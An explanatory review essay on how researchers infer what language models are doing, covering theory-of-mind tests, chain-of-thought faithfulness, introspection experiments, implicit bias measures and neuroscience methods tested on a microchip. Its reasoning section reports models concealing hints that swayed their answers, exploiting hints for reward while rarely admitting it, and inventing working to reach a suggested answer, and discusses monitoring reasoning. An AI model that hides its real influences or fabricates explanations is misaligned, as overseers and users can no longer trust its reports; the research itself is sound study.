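Van Rooij and Guest think psychology and AI can still work together fruitfully, for instance by studying the scope and limits of computational models of human cognition. Millière and Rathkopf accept that psychology's methods cannot be transferred to language models unchanged, because those methods rely on assumptions about how people work. They recommend first using human abilities as a guide to what to look for, then combining careful behavioural experiments with studies of a model's internal mechanisms.

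Researchers also broadly agree that controlled experiments matter. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023), a reply to Bowers and colleagues, accepts that a successful model must explain the results of experiments designed to test hypotheses, but adds that it must account for other observations too. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023), who defend deep networks as a general framework for modelling the mind, also say that individual psychological findings matter.

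Both sides cite the same experiment, in which Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on pictures of cats with elephant skin. Taylor and Taylor use it to show what psychology can offer AI, and Bowers and colleagues use it to show what Brain-Score leaves out. When a network calls the cat an elephant, engineers have something specific to work on, such as the textures in its training pictures, but they can't learn what to change from a low score on a ranking.

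## Can behaviour alone show what a system is doing?

Both sides want controlled experiments, but they disagree about how much anyone can infer from them. Taylor and Taylor think a well-designed series of tests can reveal the process behind a system's behaviour. Vilas and colleagues warn that researchers who start from behaviour can be misled, because different mechanisms can produce the same observation.

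Nobody disputes this last point. A program that multiplies numbers and a program that looks up the answers in a stored table will agree on every problem in the table. An experimenter can tell them apart only with a problem for which they should give different answers, such as one too large for the table. More generally, how strongly a result favours explanation A over explanation B depends on the ratio

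P(result | A) ÷ P(result | B)

If a system would answer correctly 90 per cent of the time under both explanation A and explanation B, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and a correct answer is no reason to prefer A. If it would answer correctly only 5 per cent of the time under B, the ratio is 18, and a correct answer favours A. Researchers can make this comparison only for explanations they have thought of, so the disagreement is about whether they can think of all the serious rivals and find tests that separate them.

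### The story of the mislabelled bag

Much of this argument has been about *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Psychologists often test it with stories in which a character has a false belief, because a child can answer questions about a true belief by describing the facts. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 58 papers on theory of mind in machines and reports that most of the work has used false-belief tests.

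In one such story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. A language model then completes two sentences. The first, about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, is used to check that the model has followed the story. The second is about what Sam tells a friend she has found, and the correct answer is "chocolate".

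A model could give that answer without tracking what Sam believes. It might always repeat the label, or always answer as if the person in this kind of story is wrong. Small changes to the story separate these possibilities.

| Change to the story | If the model tracks Sam's belief | If it repeats the label | If it assumes Sam is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Chocolate | Chocolate | Chocolate |
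| Sam looks inside first | Popcorn | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| The label says "popcorn" | Popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate |
| Sam's cousin tells her what is inside, and she believes him | Popcorn | Chocolate | Chocolate |

### Kosinski's results and Ullman's alterations

The first version of the best-known study, Kosinski's (2023) *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, did not include these changes. It gave several models 40 false-belief tasks. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40 per cent, a 2022 version solved 70 per cent, and a later version, usually called GPT-3.5, solved 90 per cent.

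The psychologist Tomer Ullman then altered two of the stories in ways that should not confuse anyone with a theory of mind. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reports the probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to each possible next word. When the bag was transparent, the model still assigned a 95 per cent probability to Sam believing that it contained chocolate. The figure was 98 per cent when Sam could not read, and 87 per cent when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. The model assigned a 99 per cent probability to Mark thinking that the cat was still in the basket, even though he had moved it himself.

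Some answers also depended on trivial details of the prompt. When Ullman used a sentence about what Sam loves eating, the model correctly favoured popcorn for the transparent bag, by 58 per cent to 36. Adding an extra space to the prompt made it favour chocolate.

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplication problems right and fails completely on 213 × 261, it probably has not learned to multiply. Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, so nobody could tell how common the failures were. He also suggested that the model might not understand transparency, just as poor children failed an intelligence test item because they didn't know the word "regatta".

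Kosinski revised the tasks, partly in response to critics. In the later version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, each task consists of eight stories: the original, three controls like those in the table, and a reversed copy of each with the popcorn and chocolate swapped. A model solves a task only if it correctly completes two sentences for each story, 16 in all. GPT-3.5's score fell from 90 to 60 per cent when Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20 per cent when he added the controls. Much of its early success therefore seems to have come from something other than tracking beliefs. GPT-4's score fell only from 95 to 75 per cent.

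Kosinski describes GPT-4's result as similar to that of six-year-old children. The comparison is rough, because his scoring was stricter than in most studies of children. Solving a task required completing all 16 of its sentences correctly. If GPT-4's errors were independent, it would need to complete about 98 per cent of the sentences correctly to solve 75 per cent of the tasks, since 0.98 to the power of 16 is about 0.72. He also found that models that did well on stories about mislabelled containers did well on stories about moved objects, with a correlation of 0.98. He takes this as a sign that both scores depend on one ability. But the 11 models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and newer models were better at almost everything, so the scores would probably have risen together even without a shared ability.

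The controls make the two shortcuts in the table poor explanations of GPT-4's score, but they don't rule out every alternative. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend testing for others, such as associative learning (learning which things tend to occur together). They note that researchers who study animals have faced the same difficulty and have gradually built their case from several kinds of evidence.

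### What passing would show

All these models are several years old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Ullman expected later models to pass his altered tasks, but that would still leave the question of what their success showed.

Kosinski argues that if language models pass the standard tests of theory of mind, then either they have a theory of mind or the tests never measured it, even in people. Ullman thinks we can reject both options, because we know more about children than their answers. A child has read far less than a language model and has a brain like other people's, so it's reasonable to accept theory of mind as the explanation for the child's answers and doubt it for the model's. Similarly, an engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, which psychologists use to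 find out whether animals recognise themselves, but this would be no reason to stop using the test on chimpanzees.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) later developed this argument in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. They think much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. It can mean that a model gives the same answers as people, or that it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Most of the favourable evidence concerns the answers, while most of the unfavourable evidence comes from altered tests aimed at the computation, so both sides could be correct. The first meaning may be enough for someone who only wants to know how a chatbot will respond to customers, provided that the tests resemble the customers' questions. It is not enough for someone who wants to explain the responses, or to predict them in situations that no test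 has covered.

### Clever Hans and the tactless remark

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight. The horse had learned to stop tapping when the questioner made a small, unconscious movement. Researchers now call a success "Clever Hans" when it comes from a cue that the test's designer overlooked. Pfungst identified the cue entirely through experiments on behaviour, although sceptics cite the story as a warning.

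A test that a horse can pass in this way has low *construct validity*, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. The same test can have high construct validity for one kind of participant and low for another. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) provide a good example in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They gave several tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2-70B, in 15 separate sessions per test, and compared the results with those of human participants, who numbered 1,907 across all the experiments. The people and all three models were almost perfect on ordinary false-belief stories, so these stories could not be used to tell them apart.

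The results were very different for stories about a faux pas. In one, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The main question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no. Llama 2 did better than the people, scoring 100 per cent in all but one session, while GPT-4 did clearly worse than they did.

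The correct answer to this question was "no" in every story, so a model that always assumed ignorance would get full marks. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote three versions of six new stories. In the first version, the remark suggested that the speaker did not know the relevant fact, in the second it suggested that they did, and in the third it suggested neither. The 900 people who read them changed their answers accordingly, and so did GPT-4. Llama 2 answered the second and third versions similarly. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, even those without one. Its high score on the original test was probably due mostly to bias.

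GPT-4's low score was misleading too. When it got the question about Lisa wrong, its answer was almost always that the story did not give enough information. Only two of 349 responses from the GPT models stated that the speaker knew. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or did not know, GPT-4 was right every time. It could draw the inference but did not give it as an answer to a yes-or-no question. Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training against unsupported claims made the model too cautious, which is plausible, although they could not examine that training. The researchers discovered from the models' responses alone that the original test had ranked the two models in the wrong order.

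### When a test demands too much

GPT-4's caution is an example of a failure that has little to do with the ability being tested. Ullman's altered stories may produce other such failures. He had assumed that people would pass them easily, but when Strachan and colleagues gave them to 757 people, the participants failed on half of the alterations. Hu and colleagues note that the models still did significantly worse than the participants, so the alterations did reveal a difference, although it is harder to say what that difference is.

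In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) made small changes to the transparent-container story, each testing one possible reason for the failure. They concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Whether this is a failure of theory of mind depends partly on how the term is defined. The models could lack knowledge about transparent materials, but tracking what people believe also includes knowing what they learn by looking.

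Psychologists use the term *task demands* for whatever a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Young children who fail the usual false-belief test sometimes show signs of understanding when researchers simplify it. In 2024, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank looked for the same effect in language models by testing each ability in an easier and a harder way. For grammar, the easier way was to compare the probabilities that a model gives to a correct sentence and an incorrect one. The harder way was to ask the model which sentence is better, which also requires it to understand the question. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared choosing an answer with writing one. Models scored lower on the more demanding methods, and the gap was largest for models that were smaller or had less training. Someone who used only the demanding method might wrongly conclude that small models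 lack the ability.

Andrew Lampinen's study of complicated sentences showed that instructions matter for the same reason. Language models caught up with people when given examples that contained much less material than the people's training. Lampinen also reanalysed the earlier human data and found that the participants may initially have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

The wording of a story can affect the result. A child watching puppets chooses what to focus on, but a reader assumes that a writer mentions things for a reason. Hu and colleagues criticise an item about a hard drive whose label, "confusingly", does not match its contents. The word leads readers to expect that somebody will be confused, although the correct answer is that nobody is. They also suggest that training models to be helpful may make them too sensitive to such hints.

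As a precaution, researchers often include stories in which the character's belief is true. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) uses them as a baseline to distinguish models that lack a theory of mind from models that cannot follow the story. But a failure on these stories is ambiguous, because a model that understands the story but always repeats the label will also get some of them wrong. Kosinski's question about the bag's actual contents helps to distinguish such a model from one that cannot follow the story.

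### Looking for beliefs inside a network

The most direct reply to the sceptics would be to find the process. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues looked for it, mainly in the open model Llama-3-70B, in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). Shapira had earlier found that language models failed many altered theory-of-mind tests, which suggested that they relied on shortcuts.

In the new study's stories, two people each fill a different container with a drink. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person has no way of knowing. Prakash and colleagues proposed that the model labels the people, containers and drinks by the order in which they appear. To answer a question, it first uses the person and container to retrieve only the drink's position, such as "second", and then uses that position to retrieve the word itself. The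 researchers call each retrieval a *lookback*.

They tested this with activation patching. Suppose one story mentions beer and then coffee, and the correct answer is "coffee". A second story introduces the people in the opposite order and has different drinks, and its correct answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copy the model's activations at the final token of the second story and insert them while the model processes the first story. If these activations contain the word "tea", the model should now answer "tea". If they contain only the position "first", it should answer "beer", which is not the correct answer to either story.

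Patching any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", while patching layers after 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. A simple association between words would not explain why the model answered "beer", so these results are strong evidence that the model first retrieves a position and then a word.

This finding is weaker evidence of a theory of mind, because the same procedure could answer a question about who poured which drink, with no mention of beliefs. A more relevant finding is that when a story states that one person can see what the other is doing, the model seems to create a marker for this relationship and use it to add the other person's actions to the observer's knowledge. However, these stories state directly who can see whom. With Ullman's transparent bag, the model would have to work that out first, so a model with this mechanism could still fail. The main experiments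 also used only stories that the model had answered correctly, so they do not explain its mistakes.

### A checklist for behavioural tests

Together, these studies suggest what a researcher should check before inferring a process from a model's answers.

- **New items and a fixed model.** Developers can train a model on published failures, which raises its score on those items without necessarily changing how it handles others. Hu and colleagues recommend open models that stay the same between tests.
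- **Matched and reversed versions.** For each suspected shortcut, at least one version should have a correct answer that the shortcut would get wrong.
- **A separate comprehension question.** This shows whether the model followed the facts of the story.
- **More than one way to answer.** If a model fails when it has to write an answer but succeeds when it can choose one, the format is part of the problem.
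- **People under the same conditions.** They should receive the same items, instructions and practice, because researchers often overestimate how well people will do.
- **Neutral wording.** Words such as "confusingly" can give away an answer or suggest a wrong one.
- **An unfamiliar situation that needs the same ability.** In AGENT, a set of tests that Hu and colleagues recommend, a model can learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge over a pit. The test then shows a character who can save effort by going through a hole in a barrier.

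Word statistics are another possible explanation for behaviour, and researchers can measure them directly. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes how Sean Trott and others tested this explanation in people. They used GPT-3 to calculate how predictable each answer to a false-belief story was from the text alone, then checked whether the character's knowledge affected people's answers beyond what this predictability could explain. According to Hu and colleagues, GPT-3 did poorly at matching or explaining people's behaviour.

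### What would settle the dispute

Even with a longer checklist, researchers could miss a rival explanation. But they could measure how often they infer the right process from behaviour. One group would study an open model using only its answers. Before anyone looked inside the model, this group would publish the process it had inferred, the rivals it had rejected, and the predictions each implied about the model's activations. A second group, who did not know which process the first group favoured, would then test these predictions by changing the activations.

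For the mislabelled bag, the first group might infer that the model keeps a single record of what Sam has seen. If so, replacing that record with one from a story in which she looked inside should change several answers together, including what she tells her friend and whether the popcorn surprises her. If the model instead uses a different shortcut for each question, replacing any single record should not change all of these answers.

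One success would not settle much, so the groups would need to repeat this for many abilities and several models. If each prediction had three equally plausible candidates, guessing would be right about a third of the time. A success rate close to that would support the sceptics, and a much higher one would support Taylor and Taylor. The rate might also vary by ability, since researchers may be good at inferring how models search a picture but poor at inferring how models reason about people.

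Campbell and colleagues inferred from models' mistakes on visual tasks that the features of different objects interfere with one another, and later work on the internals of one open model supported this inference. But they had not tested that model, and this is a single case, which people may remember partly because the inference turned out to be right. Publishing every prediction in advance would prevent researchers from reporting only their successes.

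The internal tests would need checks of their own, since researchers can find almost any algorithm in a network if they use a flexible enough alignment map. Hu and colleagues also point out that researchers who look inside a model still have to define which internal variables would count as beliefs. The results would be most useful for models whose weights are secret. Outsiders can study these models only through their behaviour, and they currently have little idea how often their explanations are right.

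## Are a system's own explanations evidence?

Someone who cannot examine a language model's activations can still ask it why it gave an answer. It will usually reply with a fluent and plausible explanation, much as people do when asked why they took a job. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether such explanations are evidence of how people think. Language models learned to write from human text that includes many of these explanations, so the fluency of a model's explanation is not by itself a reason to believe it.

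### What people get wrong about their own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

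In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. Across eight such tasks, memorising the relevant pair doubled the average frequency of the expected answer, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

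People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise did not lower their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent of them said it had.

Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions by judging what would be a plausible cause, without consulting any memory of the process. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application. They varied five facts in the applicant's file, such as whether she had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee during the interview. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how much each fact had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed what effect such facts would have.

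| Quality rated | Correlation of participants' reports with the real effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The participants were right about intelligence, presumably because everyone knows that good grades make a person seem clever. But the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

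Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge weaknesses in their studies. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The students who said they named Tide because it was the best-known brand may have been partly right, since the word pairs could have helped without being the main cause. And they had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong.

### When people's reports are reliable

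Three years later, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. People can report what they are paying attention to, which they hold briefly in short-term memory. If asked about something they never noticed, they have to infer an answer. Reports are therefore most reliable when people think aloud during a task or answer specific questions about it immediately afterwards.

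There is good evidence that the rules people say they are following can match what they do. In experiments where people sorted cards and stated their rule on each trial, Donelson Dulany and Daniel O'Connell found that people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Ericsson and Simon point out that many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed asked for information that nobody could have remembered. People cannot recall why they behaved differently from another group, because they never made that comparison while doing the task. By the same reasoning, a shopper has no memory of what she would have chosen if the stockings had been in a different order.

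The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon accept that people report little about steps that practice has made automatic. They also quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of someone thinking aloud is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it leaves out. Even under good conditions, reports can be inaccurate. Later experiments found substantial forgetting or invention in after-the-fact reports on every task they included, so researchers still need to check reports against other evidence.

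### Do reasoning models mention the hints they use?

Models that write out their reasoning before answering are doing something like thinking aloud. Researchers call this reasoning *faithful* if it accurately states what influenced the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic tested this in much the same way as Nisbett and Wilson had tested shoppers, by adding an influence and checking whether the model mentioned it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, later used the same basic procedure on 12 models with publicly available weights:

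1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a wrong answer, for instance by claiming that a Stanford professor believes it.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

This is a better experiment than the one with word pairs. Nisbett and Wilson could only estimate how many students the pairs had influenced, because a student who repeated the task would remember the first attempt. With a model, researchers can compare two fresh attempts at the same question and identify which answers changed.

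According to Young, Chen's team found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so the models were not leaving it out to save space. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young's results are considerably better on average but vary widely. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. Rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not reliably more faithful than smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more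 explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his criterion for acknowledgement was broader.

The criterion matters a lot. For his main figures, Young had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. His second method first searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

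| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

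The two methods differ most on the expert's opinion. A model can mention the professor and then present its answer as its own analysis, which would pass the word search but not the stricter judge. Anyone who reports a single faithfulness score therefore needs to say whether it measures mentioning an influence or admitting to relying on it.

Most users don't read the full reasoning. Young's keyword search found a reference to the hint in the reasoning about 87.5 per cent of the time, but in the final answer only 28.6 per cent of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. The models may just be writing short answers, but either way, a user who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

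### Does leaving out the hint make the reasoning false?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider one option and find a good argument for it. If that argument then determines the answer, the written reasoning is accurate, although it omits the professor's influence, as Duncker would have expected. Its experiments used fairly small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

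Researchers can also test faithfulness by changing the reasoning itself. Tamera Lanham and others cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. The answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. This test has no equivalent for a person thinking aloud, whose words are mainly a by-product of the thinking. A language model takes its own earlier words as input, so its written steps can be part of the process they describe.

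Incomplete reasoning can also be useful for monitoring. Bowen Baker and others argue that a monitor only needs reasoning that tends to reveal when a model is doing something dangerous, not a perfect account of the model's computation. In one encouraging result on 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time, but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. However, later models may not reveal as much. In September 2026, OpenAI said that written reasoning had become less dependable to monitor in GPT-6 Astra.

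### How a model adds and how it says it adds

The Anthropic researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's steps from Dallas to Austin also made an attribution graph for the sum 36 + 59. The model used two routes at once. One estimated the answer at about 92. The other computed the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

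When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph showed no sign of it. The researchers think the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights until it gave the right sums, while its explanations imitate the ones people have written.

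This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who also give the explanations their culture supplies. Ericsson and Simon would have predicted the failure too, since the model had to answer in one word and then describe a process that left no written trace. If it had worked through the sum in writing, it could have used the written digits to carry, and the same description might have been accurate.

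Written working can still mislead, though, because made-up steps can look as credible as real ones. The researchers asked the model to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model cannot calculate that cosine directly. In the graph, it divided 4 by 5 and wrote down the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the working changed to reach it. On a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate the root, and a wrong suggestion did not change its result.

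These cases show that a model can confidently give a wrong explanation of its method, even when its answer is correct. They don't show how often explanations are wrong, because they are single cases that the researchers chose to study.

### Inserting a concept and asking whether the model notices

In the addition example, researchers had to discover the process before they could check the report. Researchers can instead put a known state into the model and see whether the model reports it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several Claude models in experiments from 2025.

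To find the pattern for "dust", he recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. He then told the model that researchers could insert "thoughts" into its activations, added the pattern while it was responding, and asked whether it detected an inserted thought. He counted a response as a success only if it was coherent and the model answered yes, identified the concept, and reported noticing something before naming it.

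The order matters because adding the pattern makes the model more likely to write "dust". If asked "What are you thinking about?", the model could answer "I am thinking about dust" without having recognised anything unusual. A model that notices the word is out of place only after writing it has just read its own output, as anyone else could.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never claimed to detect a thought, and neither did the other Claude models released to the public. Lindsey also checked some simpler explanations:

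- The patterns might make the model say yes to everything. But they did not increase its yes answers to unrelated questions.
- The model might claim to detect a thought just to have an excuse to mention the concept. When Lindsey invited it to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

In one failed trial with "ocean" inserted, the model responded that it detected nothing, then added that the ocean remained calm. When the inserted pattern was too strong, the concept dominated the model's output or the text became garbled.

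If a concept were inserted in 100 of 200 trials, and a model detected 20 of them with no false alarms, every yes would be right. But 80 of its 180 noes would be wrong, so after a no there would still be a 44 per cent chance that a concept had been inserted. The true false-alarm rate may also be above zero, because a rate of 2 or 3 per cent could produce no false alarms in 100 trials.

Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, without the model learning of that state by reading its own output. He also requires the model to represent the fact that it is in that state, but he did not demonstrate this directly. Even a successful report may contain invented details. One described the inserted concept as "overly intense", which the experiment could not confirm.

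A later paper, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), scores detecting an inserted concept separately from identifying it. This is sensible because a model might detect a disturbance and only guess what it was. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that models can detect concepts that researchers inserted earlier. But in all these experiments researchers add an artificial state to the model, and a model that detects such a state may still be poor at identifying the ordinary causes of its answers.

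### Stereotypes that direct questions miss

Another reason for psychologists to distrust direct questions is that people may hide attitudes they consider unacceptable. In the Implicit Association Test, people instead sort faces or names together with good and bad words as quickly as they can, and researchers infer their associations from their speed.

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), by Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues, adapted this idea for chatbots. GPT-4 showed bias on the new, indirect measures but not on three standard benchmarks. As *Could you be wrong* (2025) explains, the researchers gave a model two names, such as John and Sara, and a list of words such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen", and told it to pair each word with a name and write nothing else. Most of the models that passed direct tests still made stereotyped pairings.

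*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used the same method with the words "cisgender" and "transgender". One can calculate a score of this kind as

bias = share of positive words paired with "cisgender" + share of negative words paired with "transgender" − 1

If a model pairs 8 of 10 positive words with "cisgender" and 7 of 10 negative words with "transgender", its score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but their pairings scored above zero in most cases, whatever the language of the test.

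It is less clear what the pairings measure. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes a long debate about whether the human test reveals personal prejudice or only associations people absorb from their surroundings. Language models learn which words occur together, so a stereotyped pairing may reflect what is common in their training text without predicting how they would treat a job applicant. The paper also reports that reasoning before answering reduces some of these biases, so the result depends partly on whether the model reasons first.

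Developers train chatbots to reject stereotypes, and a model may do so consistently whenever the question makes the issue obvious, so its direct answer doesn't have to be a lie or a failure of self-knowledge. *Could you be wrong* reports that ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its own pairings when asked to reconsider them. The correction was useful, but the model could have made it by reading the list, as any observer could.

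### When a report adds evidence

Suppose a bank's language model rejects a loan application and generates the statement that the applicant's place of birth made no difference. If an examiner changes only the birthplace on many applications and the decisions stay the same, the statement has correctly predicted the model's behaviour in new cases.

A correct prediction makes the report useful, but it doesn't show that the model has special knowledge of itself. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the model would also have to predict its behaviour better than an outsider, either a person or a different model, with the same information. Lindsey cites earlier studies in which models had some ability to predict their own behaviour. That ability counts as self-knowledge only if it exceeds the outsider's.

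The examiner should also check whether the model credits hints that did not affect its answer, as the students did with the power saw. Young's results cannot show how often this happens, because he judged only cases in which the hint had changed the answer. Mentioning a hint is evidence that it affected the answer only if the model mentions hints more often when they have an effect than when they do not.

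A stricter test is to change the internal process that produces the answer and see whether the model's explanation changes too. For the sum 36 + 59, researchers could disrupt the route that estimates the answer's rough size and ask the model again how it adds. If it still describes carrying the 1, its explanation probably doesn't depend on how it did the sum.

Researchers who test a system's explanation by altering its internal states would have to be sure that they were changing the real cause of the behaviour. In Gurnee and colleagues' line-length experiment, altering the count in Claude's J-space changed the length that the model reported but not where it broke the lines. If a report explains the behaviour, the two should change together.

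A report that passed both tests in many varied cases would deserve some trust in cases nobody could check. None of the reports described here has yet met that standard for an ordinary decision such as a loan. Outsiders can run the first test on any model that will answer their questions, but for the second they need access to its activations.

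## Do brain-science methods find the right answer when it is known?

Researchers who change a network's activations to test an explanation must choose what to change, and they often use methods like those of neuroscience to do so. Nobody knows the right answer for a brain or an ordinary AI system, so researchers can check these methods against it only on a system that people already understand, such as a computer chip or a network built for the purpose.

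### Three video games on one chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a chip, the MOS 6502, as if it were an animal. The chip powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed one under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) were connected, and built a simulation accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated each game as a behaviour and recorded every simulated transistor while the game started up.

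Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by sending two stored numbers to a circuit that adds them. The adding circuit is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard analyses would lead towards this description.

They first lesioned the chip, disabling each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checking whether each game still drew its first picture. They found that 1,560 transistors were essential to all three games, 200 to only two, and 186 to only one. Those 186 do simple jobs such as helping to add numbers, and presumably some games used an operation during start-up that the others did not. Someone who knew nothing about chips might wrongly conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors".

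To plot tuning curves, the researchers counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a "spike", like the firing of a neuron, and plotted how often each transistor spiked against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to a particular brightness, much as Hubel and Wiesel's neurons were tuned to a particular angle. But none of the five that Jonas and Kording show as examples was directly involved in setting the brightness.

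Other analyses gave a mix of true, false and unhelpful results. In the table, the accumulator is the part of the chip that holds the results of arithmetic, and the registers are other small storage locations.

| Analysis | Result | How the chip works |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types, some with recognisable roles | There is only one physical type of transistor |
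| Averaging activity over each region | Rhythms that resemble those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's (Granger causality) | The registers affect the accumulator, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not affect the registers | Each affects the other |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

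More data would not have solved the problem, because Jonas and Kording already had a perfect wiring diagram and a record of every transistor, which neuroscientists can only hope for. They conclude that the analyses found real structure but revealed much less than an electrical engineering student learns about a processor.

### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording accept that people should be careful about generalising between chips and brains. Neurons are noisy, work in parallel and typically have far more inputs than a transistor, and they evolved without a designer's plan. But Jonas and Kording argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has one type of transistor, behaves the same way every time and is completely open to experiment.

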